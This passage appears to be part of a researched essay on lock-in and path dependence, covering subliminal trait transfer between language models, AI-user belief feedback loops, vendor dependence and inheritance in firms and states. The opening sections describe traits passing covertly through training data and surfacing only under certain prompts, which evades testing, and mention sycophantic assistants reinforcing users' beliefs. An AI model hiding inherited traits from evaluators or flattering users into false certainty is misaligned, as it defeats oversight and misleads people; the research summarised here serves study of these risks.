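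Later work with a newer model supports this condition. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was a copy of Qwen3.6 that had learned to count the letters in words. Another copy of Qwen3.6, trained as a student on the teacher's answers to general instructions, became about 17 percentage points more accurate at counting letters. A student built on a different base model, Nemotron, did not improve. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no transfer of animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

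Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that transfer through number lists is possible between different models but usually tiny. They worked mostly with very small models, which let them vary the starting weights and the training data separately. When teacher and student were copies of one model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students did so, with a median increase of less than one point.

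The effect was larger with another training method, in which the teacher scores each word of the student's own writing. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Tang and colleagues note that AI companies increasingly use this method, so traits may not stay within one family of models for much longer.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, whereas Tang and colleagues saw it in both cases. The effect can also depend on the instructions the model is given. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using instructions that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers under those instructions, but in less than 1% when the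 instructions called it Qwen. A company could easily test such a model under instructions that don't trigger the effect and wrongly conclude that it had inherited nothing from its teacher.

Testing for the teacher's exact quirk may not be enough either, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

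The closest parallel to Jacobs and Campbell's experiment is a chain of models in which each student teaches the next. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait that reached the first student weakened slowly down the chain but did not vanish. Written knowledge seems to survive less well. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models whose agents wrote a briefing for their successors, and all six lost knowledge at each handover. A chain of eight agents got about as far as a single agent did in four lives. The two experiments measure different things, but an AI developer might well pass on a useless quirk from one generation of models to the next while losing useful lessons.

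These experiments don't show that a company's incentives can pass from one model to the next in the same way. The traits studied were mostly favourite animals and simple skills, and the researchers usually introduced them on purpose. A developer who suspects an inherited trait can also go back to a base model that predates it, if someone has kept a copy.

### Fading and tipping

The light experiment is the clearest case of a group reproducing something that did it no good. Participants gained nothing by saying 15 inches rather than 10, so each newcomer was free to drift towards what they saw, and the norm faded without any opposition. Traits passed down a chain of models also serve no purpose and weaken over time, but slowly, perhaps because nothing in the data each student model gets from its teacher contradicts them.

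The names and letters were just as arbitrary, but a player who dropped them while others kept them lost money or points. These conventions usually held, rather than fading, until a committed minority was large enough, and then the group abandoned them almost completely. The threshold was about a quarter of the group in people and ranged from zero to two-thirds among AI agents.

The same penalty that protects a convention from slow decay can also leave it open to sudden reversal. A reformer who sees no gradual change may therefore be close to success or far from it. In Centola's groups, the results were very different with 21% and 25% of members committed to change, although the two shares were only four percentage points apart.

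### Why owners and enforcers make a difference

In those groups, nobody owned the old name or had the power to expel the confederates, and once everyone had switched, they could earn exactly as much as before. But an institution usually has people who would lose from a change and who can pay or punish others to prevent it.

A simple calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose a player earns 1 for matching a partner and 0 otherwise, and an owner pays a bonus *b* to anyone who uses the old name. If a share *x* of the other players uses the new name, it pays *x* on average, while the old name pays (1 − *x*) + *b*. The new name is the better choice only if:

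x > (1 + b) ÷ 2

Without a bonus for using the old name, a player should switch once more than half of the others have. With a bonus of 0.5, more than three-quarters must switch first. With a bonus of 1 or more, a player never gains by switching, even if everyone else has. The committed minority can be smaller than these shares, because early converts join it. A fine for using the new name works the same way. Once the bonus or fine is large enough, recruiting more dissenters doesn't help, and a reformer has to cut off the money or take away the power to punish.

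When Centola and colleagues gave the simulated people in their model a small bias towards the established name, the minority needed to overturn it was only slightly larger. In the AI experiments, the stronger letter had a much bigger advantage, built into the AI model, and the share needed could exceed half.

When enforcers can fine only a limited number of people, each dissenter's expected fine falls as dissent spreads. If the limit is five people per round, five dissenters will all pay, but fifty will each face a one-in-ten chance of paying. An institution that looks stable may therefore collapse quickly once enough people defy it together, though it is hard to get that many to start at the same time.

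Institutions also keep their rules outside their members' heads. Zucker (1987) defines them partly as rule-like patterns embedded in formal structures that don't depend on particular people. In the dark-room experiment, the norm existed only in what people said aloud, and it weakened as they left. In a company, newcomers still learn the rules from contracts, pay scales and targets after all the founders have gone.

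Customs without such support can disappear quickly. MacNeil and Sherif recall that enlisted men in the US Army used to address officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" Old soldiers taught this custom to the first conscripts of the Second World War with some success. After a year of war, hardly anyone still followed it, partly because so many newcomers had arrived at once. A fast-growing AI company could lose its founders' informal habits in the same way, including the careful ones, while keeping everything built into its contracts and pay.

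These thresholds are hard to apply to AI development mainly because players in a naming game want to match one another. Companies that use a common technical standard or format for reporting accidents are in much the same position, and a committed quarter of the industry might well get the rest to follow. Slowing down is different for any company that would profit from its rivals' restraint. If a quarter of AI companies slowed down, the others would have a stronger reason to keep going, because they could take the slower companies' customers.

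## What data on AI in use show about dependence

In the naming games, researchers decided who met whom and how much a match was worth. Outside the laboratory, millions of people consult the same few AI models, and companies train later models partly on what those people write. Records of this use might show whether people are getting stuck with a belief or a supplier, but most show only that AI is popular, and many popular products are easy to drop. Evidence of a switching cost must show what leaving would take, and evidence of lock-in must give some reason to think that people won't leave.

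### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Tianyi Alex Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues, describes how chatbots could entrench a false belief without anyone intending it. A user tells an AI what she thinks. The company trains the AI on her messages and everyone else's, so it picks up its users' views. When she later asks it a question, its answer partly repeats her own opinion, but she takes it for independent confirmation. She becomes more confident, and the next version of the AI is trained on her more confident messages.

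Qiu and colleagues turn this into a model with N participants (one AI and N − 1 users) who try to estimate an unknown number, such as the height of a mountain. In each round, everyone takes a new measurement with some random error. The users also see the AI's current estimate, and the AI sees theirs. Each participant then averages all of this, giving more weight to estimates that come with more confidence.

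The AI counts a user's stated confidence at a fraction λ1 of its face value, and a user counts the AI's at a fraction λ2. Suppose every user's confidence rises by one unit. The AI adds up N − 1 discounted units, each user discounts the total again, and the amount that comes back to each user is:

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

The estimates converge on the truth if this product is below 1, because each echo is weaker than the last. Above 1, the echoes grow stronger and the whole group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong number. With 100 users and one AI, mutual trust above 0.1 is enough to push the product above 1. In numerical tests, the group approached the truth when the product was 0.9 and settled on a false value in all 15 runs when it was 1.1.

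If trust is 0.2 in each direction, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. After five round trips, an error in the first measurements has 4⁵, or about a thousand, times its original weight, and a new measurement has little effect. Early accidents decide the outcome, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

The result depends on users never realising that the AI has been learning from them, since otherwise they could give less weight to their own views when the AI repeats them. Qiu and colleagues also mention forces the model leaves out, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion.

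The formula probably exaggerates the danger of large crowds too. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would push the product above 1, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight. If the AI gave all its users together only as much weight as one person, the product could exceed 1 only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. For a personal assistant that learns from a single user, the product is λ1 × λ2, which can exceed 1 only if at least one of the two trusts the other more than itself, as a sycophantic assistant might.

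The lock-in is also less final than the paper's definition, "irreversible entrenchment", suggests. Qiu and colleagues extend their proof to trust that changes over time, but only where the loop never stops amplifying itself. If trust fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the product would fall from 4 to 0.25, and five round trips would shrink the old error by the same factor that five had enlarged it. Users would still have their own measurements to correct them. But people whose AI keeps agreeing with them have little reason to trust it less.

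### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues next replaced the numbers with opinions. They had copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play 100 people and an expert. The 100 people's starting views came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In each round, the expert read everyone's opinion and announced a summary. The 100 agents then revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust the expert.

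One of the four contentious topics was whether people would remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals because she did not step down after her second cancer diagnosis. The agents started in two opposed camps, with an average near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly all of them were close to 0.9. On every topic, the group ended near one extreme or the other.

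Averaging two balanced camps should give something near 0.5, so repeated averaging alone doesn't explain this result. Perhaps small early imbalances grew, as the mathematical model predicts. The language model may also have been biased towards one side from the start, as the Llama agents in the naming game favoured the letter M. People with different temperaments and sources of news might not converge as closely. The simulation also didn't test lock-in, because nobody gave the agents new evidence afterwards to see whether their beliefs would change.

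### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues took their data on real people from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave access to the models behind ChatGPT. It contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year. If the feedback loop is real, what people write should become less varied over time, and the narrowing should speed up whenever a model version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

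To measure variety, they extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects at the top and specific ideas at the bottom. They then measured the average size of the smallest branch containing two concepts picked at random from users' messages. A larger average means the messages are more varied. Their main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

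Among these value-laden concepts, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. A loop that narrows everyone's thinking should have reduced variety in both sets of conversations. Users may have divided their tasks between the more and less capable model, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference on moral and political subjects.

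The results around version changes fit the hypothesis better. The mix of people using a website usually changes gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of an update suggests that the update contributed to it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three updates. For one of them, a GPT-3.5 update, other measures gave weak or conflicting results. A new version also differs from the old one in more than its training data. If it is better at some task, people may use it for that task more often, which would change the mix of subjects without any feedback loop.

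Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users individually, adjusting for differences such as language and length of conversation. All six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, both from simpler measures that ignore how closely topics are related. On the main measure, which covered 181 people, a result at least this strong would turn up about 7% of the time even if updates had no effect.

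What people type is also weak evidence of what they believe. Someone who asks about abortion law every day for a month might be growing more certain of their opinion, changing it, or writing a thesis. WildChat therefore offers some evidence that the subjects people asked about narrowed around certain updates. It doesn't show lock-in, or even a switching cost, because nobody checked whether users' interests widened again after they stopped using the AI.

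The models are also old, with the newest version in the data dating from January 2024. People now use AI that remembers earlier conversations and can work for hours on its own. *MemBubble* (2026) studies how such memory reduces the variety of an AI's answers to open-ended tasks, but it uses fixed conversation histories and doesn't measure users' beliefs. Nobody appears to have repeated the WildChat test on current models. AI companies could run a much more convincing test by giving randomly chosen users different versions of a model and following them for months. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outsiders could run a smaller experiment with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

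### Losing the ability to work without AI

People may lose the ability to do things for themselves even if their opinions never change. In *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Kim, Lee and colleagues use "AI lock-in" to mean reliance so heavy that people lose skills, function less well on their own and become vulnerable when AI fails. They say that this is already emerging, from individuals up to whole countries, and that service breakdowns or conflicts between states could make it much worse. They argue largely from detailed scenarios, which can show how a failure might spread but not how likely it is.

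Medicine provides more direct evidence. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites studies which found that relying on AI for diagnosis can make practitioners worse at working without it. This loss of skill is a switching cost, because if a hospital turned off its AI, its doctors would make poorer diagnoses, at least for a while. It would be lock-in only if the doctors could not recover the skill or had no opportunity to practise.

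The greater risk may be to people who never learn the skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automated systems were relying on supervisors who had once done the work by hand, and that later supervisors would not have the same skills. The paper on security agents applies this to computer security, where juniors learn by scanning for weaknesses and reading activity logs. If AI takes over those tasks, the industry may have no way to train new experts. A doctor who is out of practice can take a refresher course, but nobody can teach one after a profession's last experienced members have retired.

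*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which dependence jumps once AI passes a certain level of ability. In this model, a society that delegated a skill for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. That figure comes from equations rather than observations of people, and it seems far too pessimistic for most skills, since medical students with textbooks and a competent teacher learn to read scans in years.

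The paper's other, more useful conclusion is that people are most vulnerable when AI never fails, because they never have to practise. An organisation could therefore schedule drills in which staff do the work without AI. These would also show how much skill people had lost, which can't be learned from the scenarios.

### What it takes to replace a supplier

Companies can also come to depend on whoever makes their AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on their own computers, and many American companies now do this with Chinese models because they are cheap and work well. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee investigated the practice for seven months. In the foreword to their joint report, the Republican chairs compare the use of these models to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress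 later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported the chairs as warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword, the chairs give those figures for foreign technology that has become deeply embedded, and their examples are physical equipment. They write that replacing AI models "can take months of work".

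The food delivery firm DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months. But it could move most other uses almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This estimate is evidence of a modest barrier to switching. However, DoorDash had some reason to make switching sound easy, because the lawmakers disapproved of its use of Chinese models.

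The report's other figures mostly show wide use. Airbnb's customer service assistant, which runs on a Chinese model, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Neither figure measures what would happen if Airbnb, or everyone who downloaded a model, tried to stop using these models.

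Removing the models from a whole country would be harder than removing one from a single company, mainly because nobody knows where they all are. Developers can rename a model, adapt it and build it into another product without telling their customers. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that people had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

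Luong also describes increasing returns, where wide adoption leads developers to improve the models and the improvements attract more users. According to the foreword, researchers at a Chinese state academy have described a strategy of creating lasting dependence through cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could still run the copies it had downloaded under older licences, so it would mostly lose access to improvements. That could become a serious loss within a year or so because the field moves so fast.

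### Several suppliers at once

Many businesses avoid relying on one AI supplier. A chart in Messer's *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (2026) shows the share of enterprises using three or more families of AI models rising from 68% to 81%. Messer is an entrepreneur who wants companies to rely less on the leading AI labs, so the figures suit his argument, but they are consistent with other accounts. Narayanan and Kapur write in *Up the Stack* that the cost of switching between models is currently minimal. At least three companies sell models of similar quality, and software tools can send a customer's requests to any of them.

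A business that uses three models might still be unable to drop any of them, for example if it uses one for customer service, another for programming and a third for legal work. But having staff who already know a rival's model, and a contract already in place, should make switching easier.

Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to make switching harder. When several firms sell nearly the same thing, competition pushes the price towards the cost of production, leaving little profit. Investors may put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To earn that back over five years at a 5% profit margin, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's current economic output. The companies therefore have a strong reason to make their products hard to leave.

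Such products can accumulate a customer's documents, past conversations and working procedures, which may not transfer to a rival even if the underlying models are interchangeable. The extreme case is an AI "digital worker" that learns how every team in a company operates. Narayanan and Kapur warn that it would become an employee nobody could fire unless its makers let customers take that knowledge elsewhere. Messer gives the older example of the database company Oracle, whose customers wrote decades of business rules in a programming language that only Oracle's software could run, so leaving meant rewriting all of them.

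Users also become attached to a model's personality. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, so many people objected that the company brought it back. No technical barrier or contract tied them to GPT-4o, and OpenAI offered them a replacement.

These efforts haven't all succeeded. OpenAI's store for customised chatbots never attracted enough developers and users to keep customers from leaving, and before signing a contract, large companies often insist on being able to take their data with them. For now, Narayanan and Kapur's evidence shows that switching costs between models are low and that AI companies have a strong incentive to raise them.

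Easy switching between suppliers doesn't make the industry's overall course easier to change. It may make it harder, because rivals can more quickly take customers from a company that slows down. Competition regulators would consider this a healthy market, but it is an obstacle for anyone who wants AI companies to slow down.

### Whether today's leaders will stay on top

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, argues that the structure of the AI market isn't settled and will depend largely on how interchangeable AI models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. Combining these two factors gives four scenarios for how the market could develop.

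| | Cheap to build a competitive model | Expensive to build a competitive model |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | "Generic AI": many companies catch up, and profits move to those who build applications | "Brent Crude AI": a few rich companies sell much the same product, as oil companies do |
| **Models differ in important ways** | "Specialized Frontiers": different companies lead in different fields, helped by data that rivals lack | "Big AI": each generation costs more, and only the largest companies can keep up |

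Only the "Big AI" scenario would justify investors' current valuations of the leading AI labs. But all four scenarios carry some risk of concentration, and the companies that supply chips and computing power do well in each. A customer might therefore have a dozen AI models to choose from, nearly all running on the same few companies' hardware.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that an AI crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

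The two arguments are compatible. In three of Gahntz's four scenarios, the leading labs are worth less than investors believe, and a sudden correction could cause the crash that Wheeler fears. Models might become cheap and interchangeable, and a few firms with enough cash could then buy the companies that had gone bankrupt selling them.

Narayanan and Kapur's history of earlier booms gives reason to doubt that the survivors would grow rich. Companies that built railways, telephone networks and airlines usually ended up with thin profits, however much the rest of the economy gained. In the late 1990s the telecoms industry expanded its capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices collapsed, and investors lost about $2 trillion.

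Gahntz and Wheeler both describe what might happen, so neither shows that the market is locked in. High concentration wouldn't show it either, since Sony once had almost all of the American market for video recorders and lost it within a few years.

A crash might not stop AI development. It would make new data centres harder to finance, and some companies would cancel training runs, but the existing data centres would still work. Bankruptcy would let their next owners buy them for a fraction of what they cost to build, and those owners could then train and sell AI more cheaply than the companies that failed.

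## Studies of how firms and states pass on their habits

When a company goes bankrupt, someone else buys its machines, and its staff take what they know to other firms. Sociologists and economists have studied how much of an organisation's character passes to other firms this way, using law firms, laser makers and car companies, whose records go back decades. Others have studied why new governments so often resemble the ones they replaced.

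### Why organisations outlast their reasons

Most countries have a single central bank, but the US Federal Reserve is made up of twelve regional ones. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, attributes this to the influence that banks in the main financial centres of the day had on the law Congress passed in 1913. He gives three reasons why such arrangements outlast the circumstances that produced them.

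People follow a custom because they expect others to. If two friends have to meet in town and can't reach each other, they will probably both go where they met last time, even if they first met there by accident.

An organisation also needs a shared shorthand of forms, jargon and standard reports, because nobody could absorb everything its members know. David takes this point from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Staff put effort into learning the shorthand, and that effort is lost if the shorthand changes. The shorthand also shapes what they notice. If a company's weekly report has a line for sales and none for complaints, staff get better at passing on sales figures. A shorthand works better the more people use it, unlike machines, which wear out with use.

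An organisation's rules have to fit together. One that recruits people for their family connections will struggle to promote them on merit. Changing how it recruits could disturb how it trains, pays and supervises people, so its managers usually make small changes that fit the existing rules.

David concludes that institutions are less flexible than technologies. Leaders often try to change the world around an institution instead of the institution itself, and if that fails, it may collapse suddenly or a rival may absorb it. This seems plausible, but it is hard to refute because it fits both centuries of stability and sudden collapse, and David offers examples rather than a test.

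Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020), in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, describe three phases in which an organisation's options narrow:

- Preformation: managers can still choose widely, though history already makes some choices likelier. One choice, perhaps a minor one, happens to start a self-reinforcing process.
- Formation: repeating the choice pays better each time, because people learn it, coordinate around it and expect it to continue. Alternatives become harder to adopt.
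- Lock-in: only small variations remain possible.

Blagoev and Schreyögg studied an organisation where people worked extremely long hours. Managers came to recruit staff, price projects and schedule meetings on the assumption that everyone would work those hours, so anyone who wanted shorter hours had to change those practices too. Such a pattern may not harm an organisation until conditions change, as they did for Kodak and Polaroid when photography became digital.

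Managers, unlike participants in a market, can order people to abandon a practice. In a computer simulation by Petermann, Schreyögg and Fürstenau, such orders worked at first, but the self-reinforcing process gradually overrode them. Evidence from real organisations is harder to get because researchers usually study an organisation only after it is stuck and reconstruct how that happened, so they can't tell how many others started the same way and escaped.

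Sydow and colleagues themselves regard lock-in as the exception. They note that a locked-in practice would fade if people stopped repeating it, but they expect the impulse to break it to come mostly from outside. Jing and Benner found that Chinese makers of military equipment switched to civilian work much more easily in a region with a wider variety of institutions.

### Likeness without ancestry

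Organisations can also become alike without one descending from another. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell 2000, a reprint of their 1983 article) describes three pressures that cause this. The first is coercion by those an organisation depends on, as when a government makes every charity publish its accounts in the same form. The second is imitation, which is tempting when nobody knows what works, because a manager can defend copying a respected organisation more easily than a failed experiment. The third is professional norms, which spread when managers train at the same schools and belong to the same professional networks.

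DiMaggio and Powell argue that managers make their organisations more similar by trying to change them. They think the state and the professions now drive this process more than competition does. If so, a practice may become universal without being especially efficient.

Two hospitals could therefore have identical ethics committees because of a common cause, such as the same law, consultant or lawsuit. But imitation makes common causes harder to distinguish from habits passed from one organization to another. A founder may copy a former employer only because it is the most respectable model available, and would have copied another firm if that one had never existed.

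### What lawyers took with them

Separating these explanations requires records of which organisations came from which. *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips, 2002) used an annual directory of lawyers to trace 513 Silicon Valley law firms between 1946 and 1996. Of these, 137 were spin-offs, meaning at least one founder had worked at another firm in the area within the previous three years.

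Spin-offs were less likely to fail in their first six years than firms whose founders had no local experience. Spin-offs whose founders came from a firm that had recently failed were about twice as likely to fail in any given year as other spin-offs. Phillips suggests that these founders brought the failed firm's poor working methods with them, although they may simply have had fewer clients to bring.

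The founder's rank also mattered. Spin-offs led by former name partners, the senior lawyers whose names a firm carries, failed at less than half the rate of those founded by former associates, who are salaried juniors. Yet coming from a large firm helped the junior founders and not the senior ones. Phillips suggests that senior lawyers were more attached to a big firm's habits, which suited a small new firm badly. A habit that harms a new firm is good evidence of inheritance, since the firm would have little reason to adopt it otherwise. But the directory recorded neither clients nor daily routines, so this explanation remains an inference.

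Phillips (2005), in *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, used the same family trees to trace a more specific trait, whether a firm made women partners. By 1996, only 18 of 134 spin-offs founded after 1962 had done so. For each spin-off, Phillips took the parent firm's history up to the founder's departure and calculated the share of that time in which the parent had at least one woman partner, and the share in which it had women associates.

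Phillips estimates that a spin-off appointed its first woman partner at about 2.4 times the rate if the parent firm had had women partners for an extra tenth of the parent's life. Among parents with the same record of women partners, an extra tenth with women associates roughly halved the rate. Women therefore had better prospects at the spin-off if the parent had employed no women lawyers than if it had employed them only as juniors.

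A firm can hold women back by accident. It might offer generous parental leave, which attracts women, and then count the leave against them when choosing partners. A founder who copies the policy with good intentions also reproduces the result.

The founders' personal experience seems to have mattered less. Once Phillips took the parent firm's history into account, the number of years a founder had worked alongside women partners had no clear effect. In about a quarter of the sample, the parent's women partners had left before the founder even arrived. (Among the 100 firms founded only by men, contact did seem to matter, though Phillips urges caution because the statistical models were harder to fit to the smaller sample.)

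Lawyers who favour promoting women may choose firms that already do it, and would have founded similar firms anyway. Founders who had joined firms with women partners were more likely to appoint one later, which is some evidence for this. But the parent firm's history still made a difference after Phillips adjusted for the share of women when each founder joined.

The estimated sizes of these effects are not very reliable, because Phillips fitted about thirty variables to only 18 appointments of a first woman partner. Taken literally, one estimate implies that spin-offs from firms with a long record of women partners appointed their first woman partner at 77 times the rate of firms with no parent. The direction of the effects is more believable, particularly because the influence of a parent's women partners was weaker in spin-offs that organised their work differently from the parent.

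### When founders leave in protest

*Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005) reviews studies of several industries and finds that disagreements over how an employer does things often play a central part in founders' decisions to leave. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that fully rational people who begin with the same beliefs can't knowingly go on disagreeing, so Klepper and Thompson had to relax the assumption of rationality slightly to explain such disputes. *Disagreements and intra-industry spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2010) later presented a new theory in which disputes over strategy drive employees to leave and start rivals.

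A dispute can lead departing employees to make a different product. In 1957, eight engineers left William Shockley's semiconductor company in California, partly because he insisted on developing a complicated four-layer diode. At their new company, Fairchild Semiconductor, they made silicon transistors instead.

Phillips found that a parent firm's history with women partners had 2.84 times as strong an effect on the new firm when the founder had been an associate as when the founder had been a partner. The ratio was 3.31 for the parent's history with women associates. One possible explanation is that partners usually leave because they disagree with the firm's methods, while associates have seen few alternatives and need to look respectable. Phillips knew each founder's rank but not their reasons for leaving, so it is unclear whether disagreement caused the difference.

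Craig Johnson, a partner at Wilson Sonsini, Silicon Valley's leading law firm, left and helped found the Venture Law Group because he wanted to change how lawyers organised their work, became partners and shared profits. Clients, however, noticed no difference in how the new firm dealt with them. Johnson apparently carried over the habits he had not set out to change.

Senior founders still kept some of their old firms' practices. In Phillips's earlier study, spin-offs led by former name partners resembled their parents more closely than other spin-offs did, both in their areas of law and in the number of associates per partner. Founders may find it harder to change unwanted habits than to address a stated grievance, which is a reason to examine AI companies founded by dissenters practice by practice.

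Firms pass on technical knowledge more predictably, because an engineer who leaves over strategy still knows how to build the old employer's products. Klepper and Sleeper (2005), in *Entry by Spinoffs*, studied every company that entered the laser industry up to 1994 and found that spin-offs inherited knowledge from their parent companies that shaped what they were like when they started.

### Old elites and new rulers

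Few states have founders who trained in another state's government, so researchers study what survives a change of rulers or rules. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that every large organisation, whatever its ideals, ends up ruled by a small group. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, which stood for equality.

Thousands of party members can't negotiate or edit a newspaper together, so they appoint full-time officials. Those officials gain expertise and control the party's money and press, while most members are content to leave the work to them. An official who used to work in a factory also has a lot to lose by going back, so keeping the organisation safe gradually becomes more important to him than its original purpose. Michels called this the "iron law of oligarchy".

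The oligarchy Michels described is a tendency rather than a law. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Lipset, Trow and Coleman described an American printers' union in which two parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other. Its officials did not live very differently from working printers, so they had less to lose if they were voted out. Where Michels is right, each organisation can develop oligarchy on its own as it grows, without inheriting it from another.

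Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain how an elite can survive reform in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008). They distinguish legal power, such as the right to vote, from power gained by other means, such as lobbying, bribery or violence. A new constitution can give citizens more legal power, but it also gives the elite a reason to spend more on the other kind.

In the simplest version of their model, the elite spends exactly enough to cancel the reform. The table illustrates this with invented figures, in which controlling economic policy is worth 100 to the elite and it has practically no chance of control without spending.

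| | Spending needed for a 70% chance of control | Expected gain to the elite |
|---|---|---|
| Old constitution | 20 | 70 − 20 = 50 |
| Democracy with modest new powers for citizens | 50 | 70 − 50 = 20 |
| Democracy with strong new powers for citizens | 80 | 70 − 80 = −10 |

Under the modest reform, the elite spends more but keeps the same chance of controlling policy, so citizens can vote but little else changes for them. Under the strong reform, control costs more than it is worth, and the elite gives up. A reformer who sees a modest change achieve nothing might therefore be too quick to conclude that a larger one would also fail. Making influence more expensive, for example by prosecuting bribery, would also help.

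The American South fits the model fairly well. Planters lost the Civil War and slavery ended, but many kept their land. Within a few decades, white elites had used violence and new voting rules to take the vote away from most Black men.

New leaders sometimes keep the old system running. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoglu and Robinson describe a marketing board that the British set up in colonial Sierra Leone, with the sole right to buy farmers' export crops. It was supposed to protect farmers from swings in world prices, but it paid them far less than their crops were worth. After independence, cocoa farmers' share of the value of their crop fell from about 48% in the mid-1960s to 19% by the time President Siaka Stevens left office in 1985.

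Stevens took over a board that could already tax farmers almost invisibly, and few people were in a position to stop him. He didn't need to learn greed from colonial officials. The board and the incentive to use it passed from one government to the next, and replacing the president would not have removed either.

### Peru's forced labour and its critics

From 1573 to 1812, Spain's colonial government made more than 200 communities in what are now Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) studies the aftermath of this system, the *mita*, by comparing districts on either side of its old boundary, along a stretch of the Andes where the land is similar.

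Almost two centuries after the *mita* ended, household consumption was about 25% lower inside its boundary, and stunted growth in children was about 6 percentage points more common. Tax records from 1572, just before the system began, show no comparable gap.

Dell traces the difference largely to land ownership. Colonial officials discouraged large estates inside the *mita* area because landowners would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, big landowners had secure property rights and enough influence to get roads built. Districts inside the area still have poorer road connections, and more of their residents grow food mainly for themselves.

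These places seem to have suffered partly from having too few powerful landowners, which doesn't fit a simple story about greedy elites. It also means that an institution's effects can last even when nobody keeps up its habits. A government could reduce these effects by building roads.

Dell's study belongs to a large literature linking events centuries ago to differences between places today. Morgan Kelly criticised the statistics used in this literature in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so a large sample may contain much less information than it appears to. If 1,000 villages lie in 20 valleys and all the villages in a valley are alike, the researcher effectively has 20 observations, and the usual formula makes the margin of error about seven times too small (√(1,000 ÷ 20) ≈ 7).

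Kelly examined 27 persistence studies from leading journals. In most of them, artificial noise with a similar geographical pattern often explained the modern outcome at least as well as the historical event did. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he added simple controls for geographical trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically shrank by more than half.

A defender can reply that this shows only that many findings could be flukes. To help settle the matter, researchers can use the method in *Spatial Correlation Robust Inference* (2022), by Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson, to calculate margins of error that allow for many kinds of resemblance between neighbours. They can also look for evidence that noise would be unlikely to produce, such as records from the centuries in between.

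Dell has some of that evidence and the comparison from 1572, and her design avoids comparing distant regions. But it depends on a single boundary, and neighbouring districts along it aren't independent of each other. The *mita* study is stronger than a bare correlation between an old map and a new one, though the 25% figure is probably less certain than it looks.

### Separating inheritance from a common cause

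The *mita* boundary helps separate the effects of the past from those of present conditions because both sides have long had the same national government and laws, which can't easily explain a gap at the old line. Sierra Leone offers no such comparison. Any ruler with a marketing board and few checks on his power might have behaved as Stevens did, whatever the British had done before.

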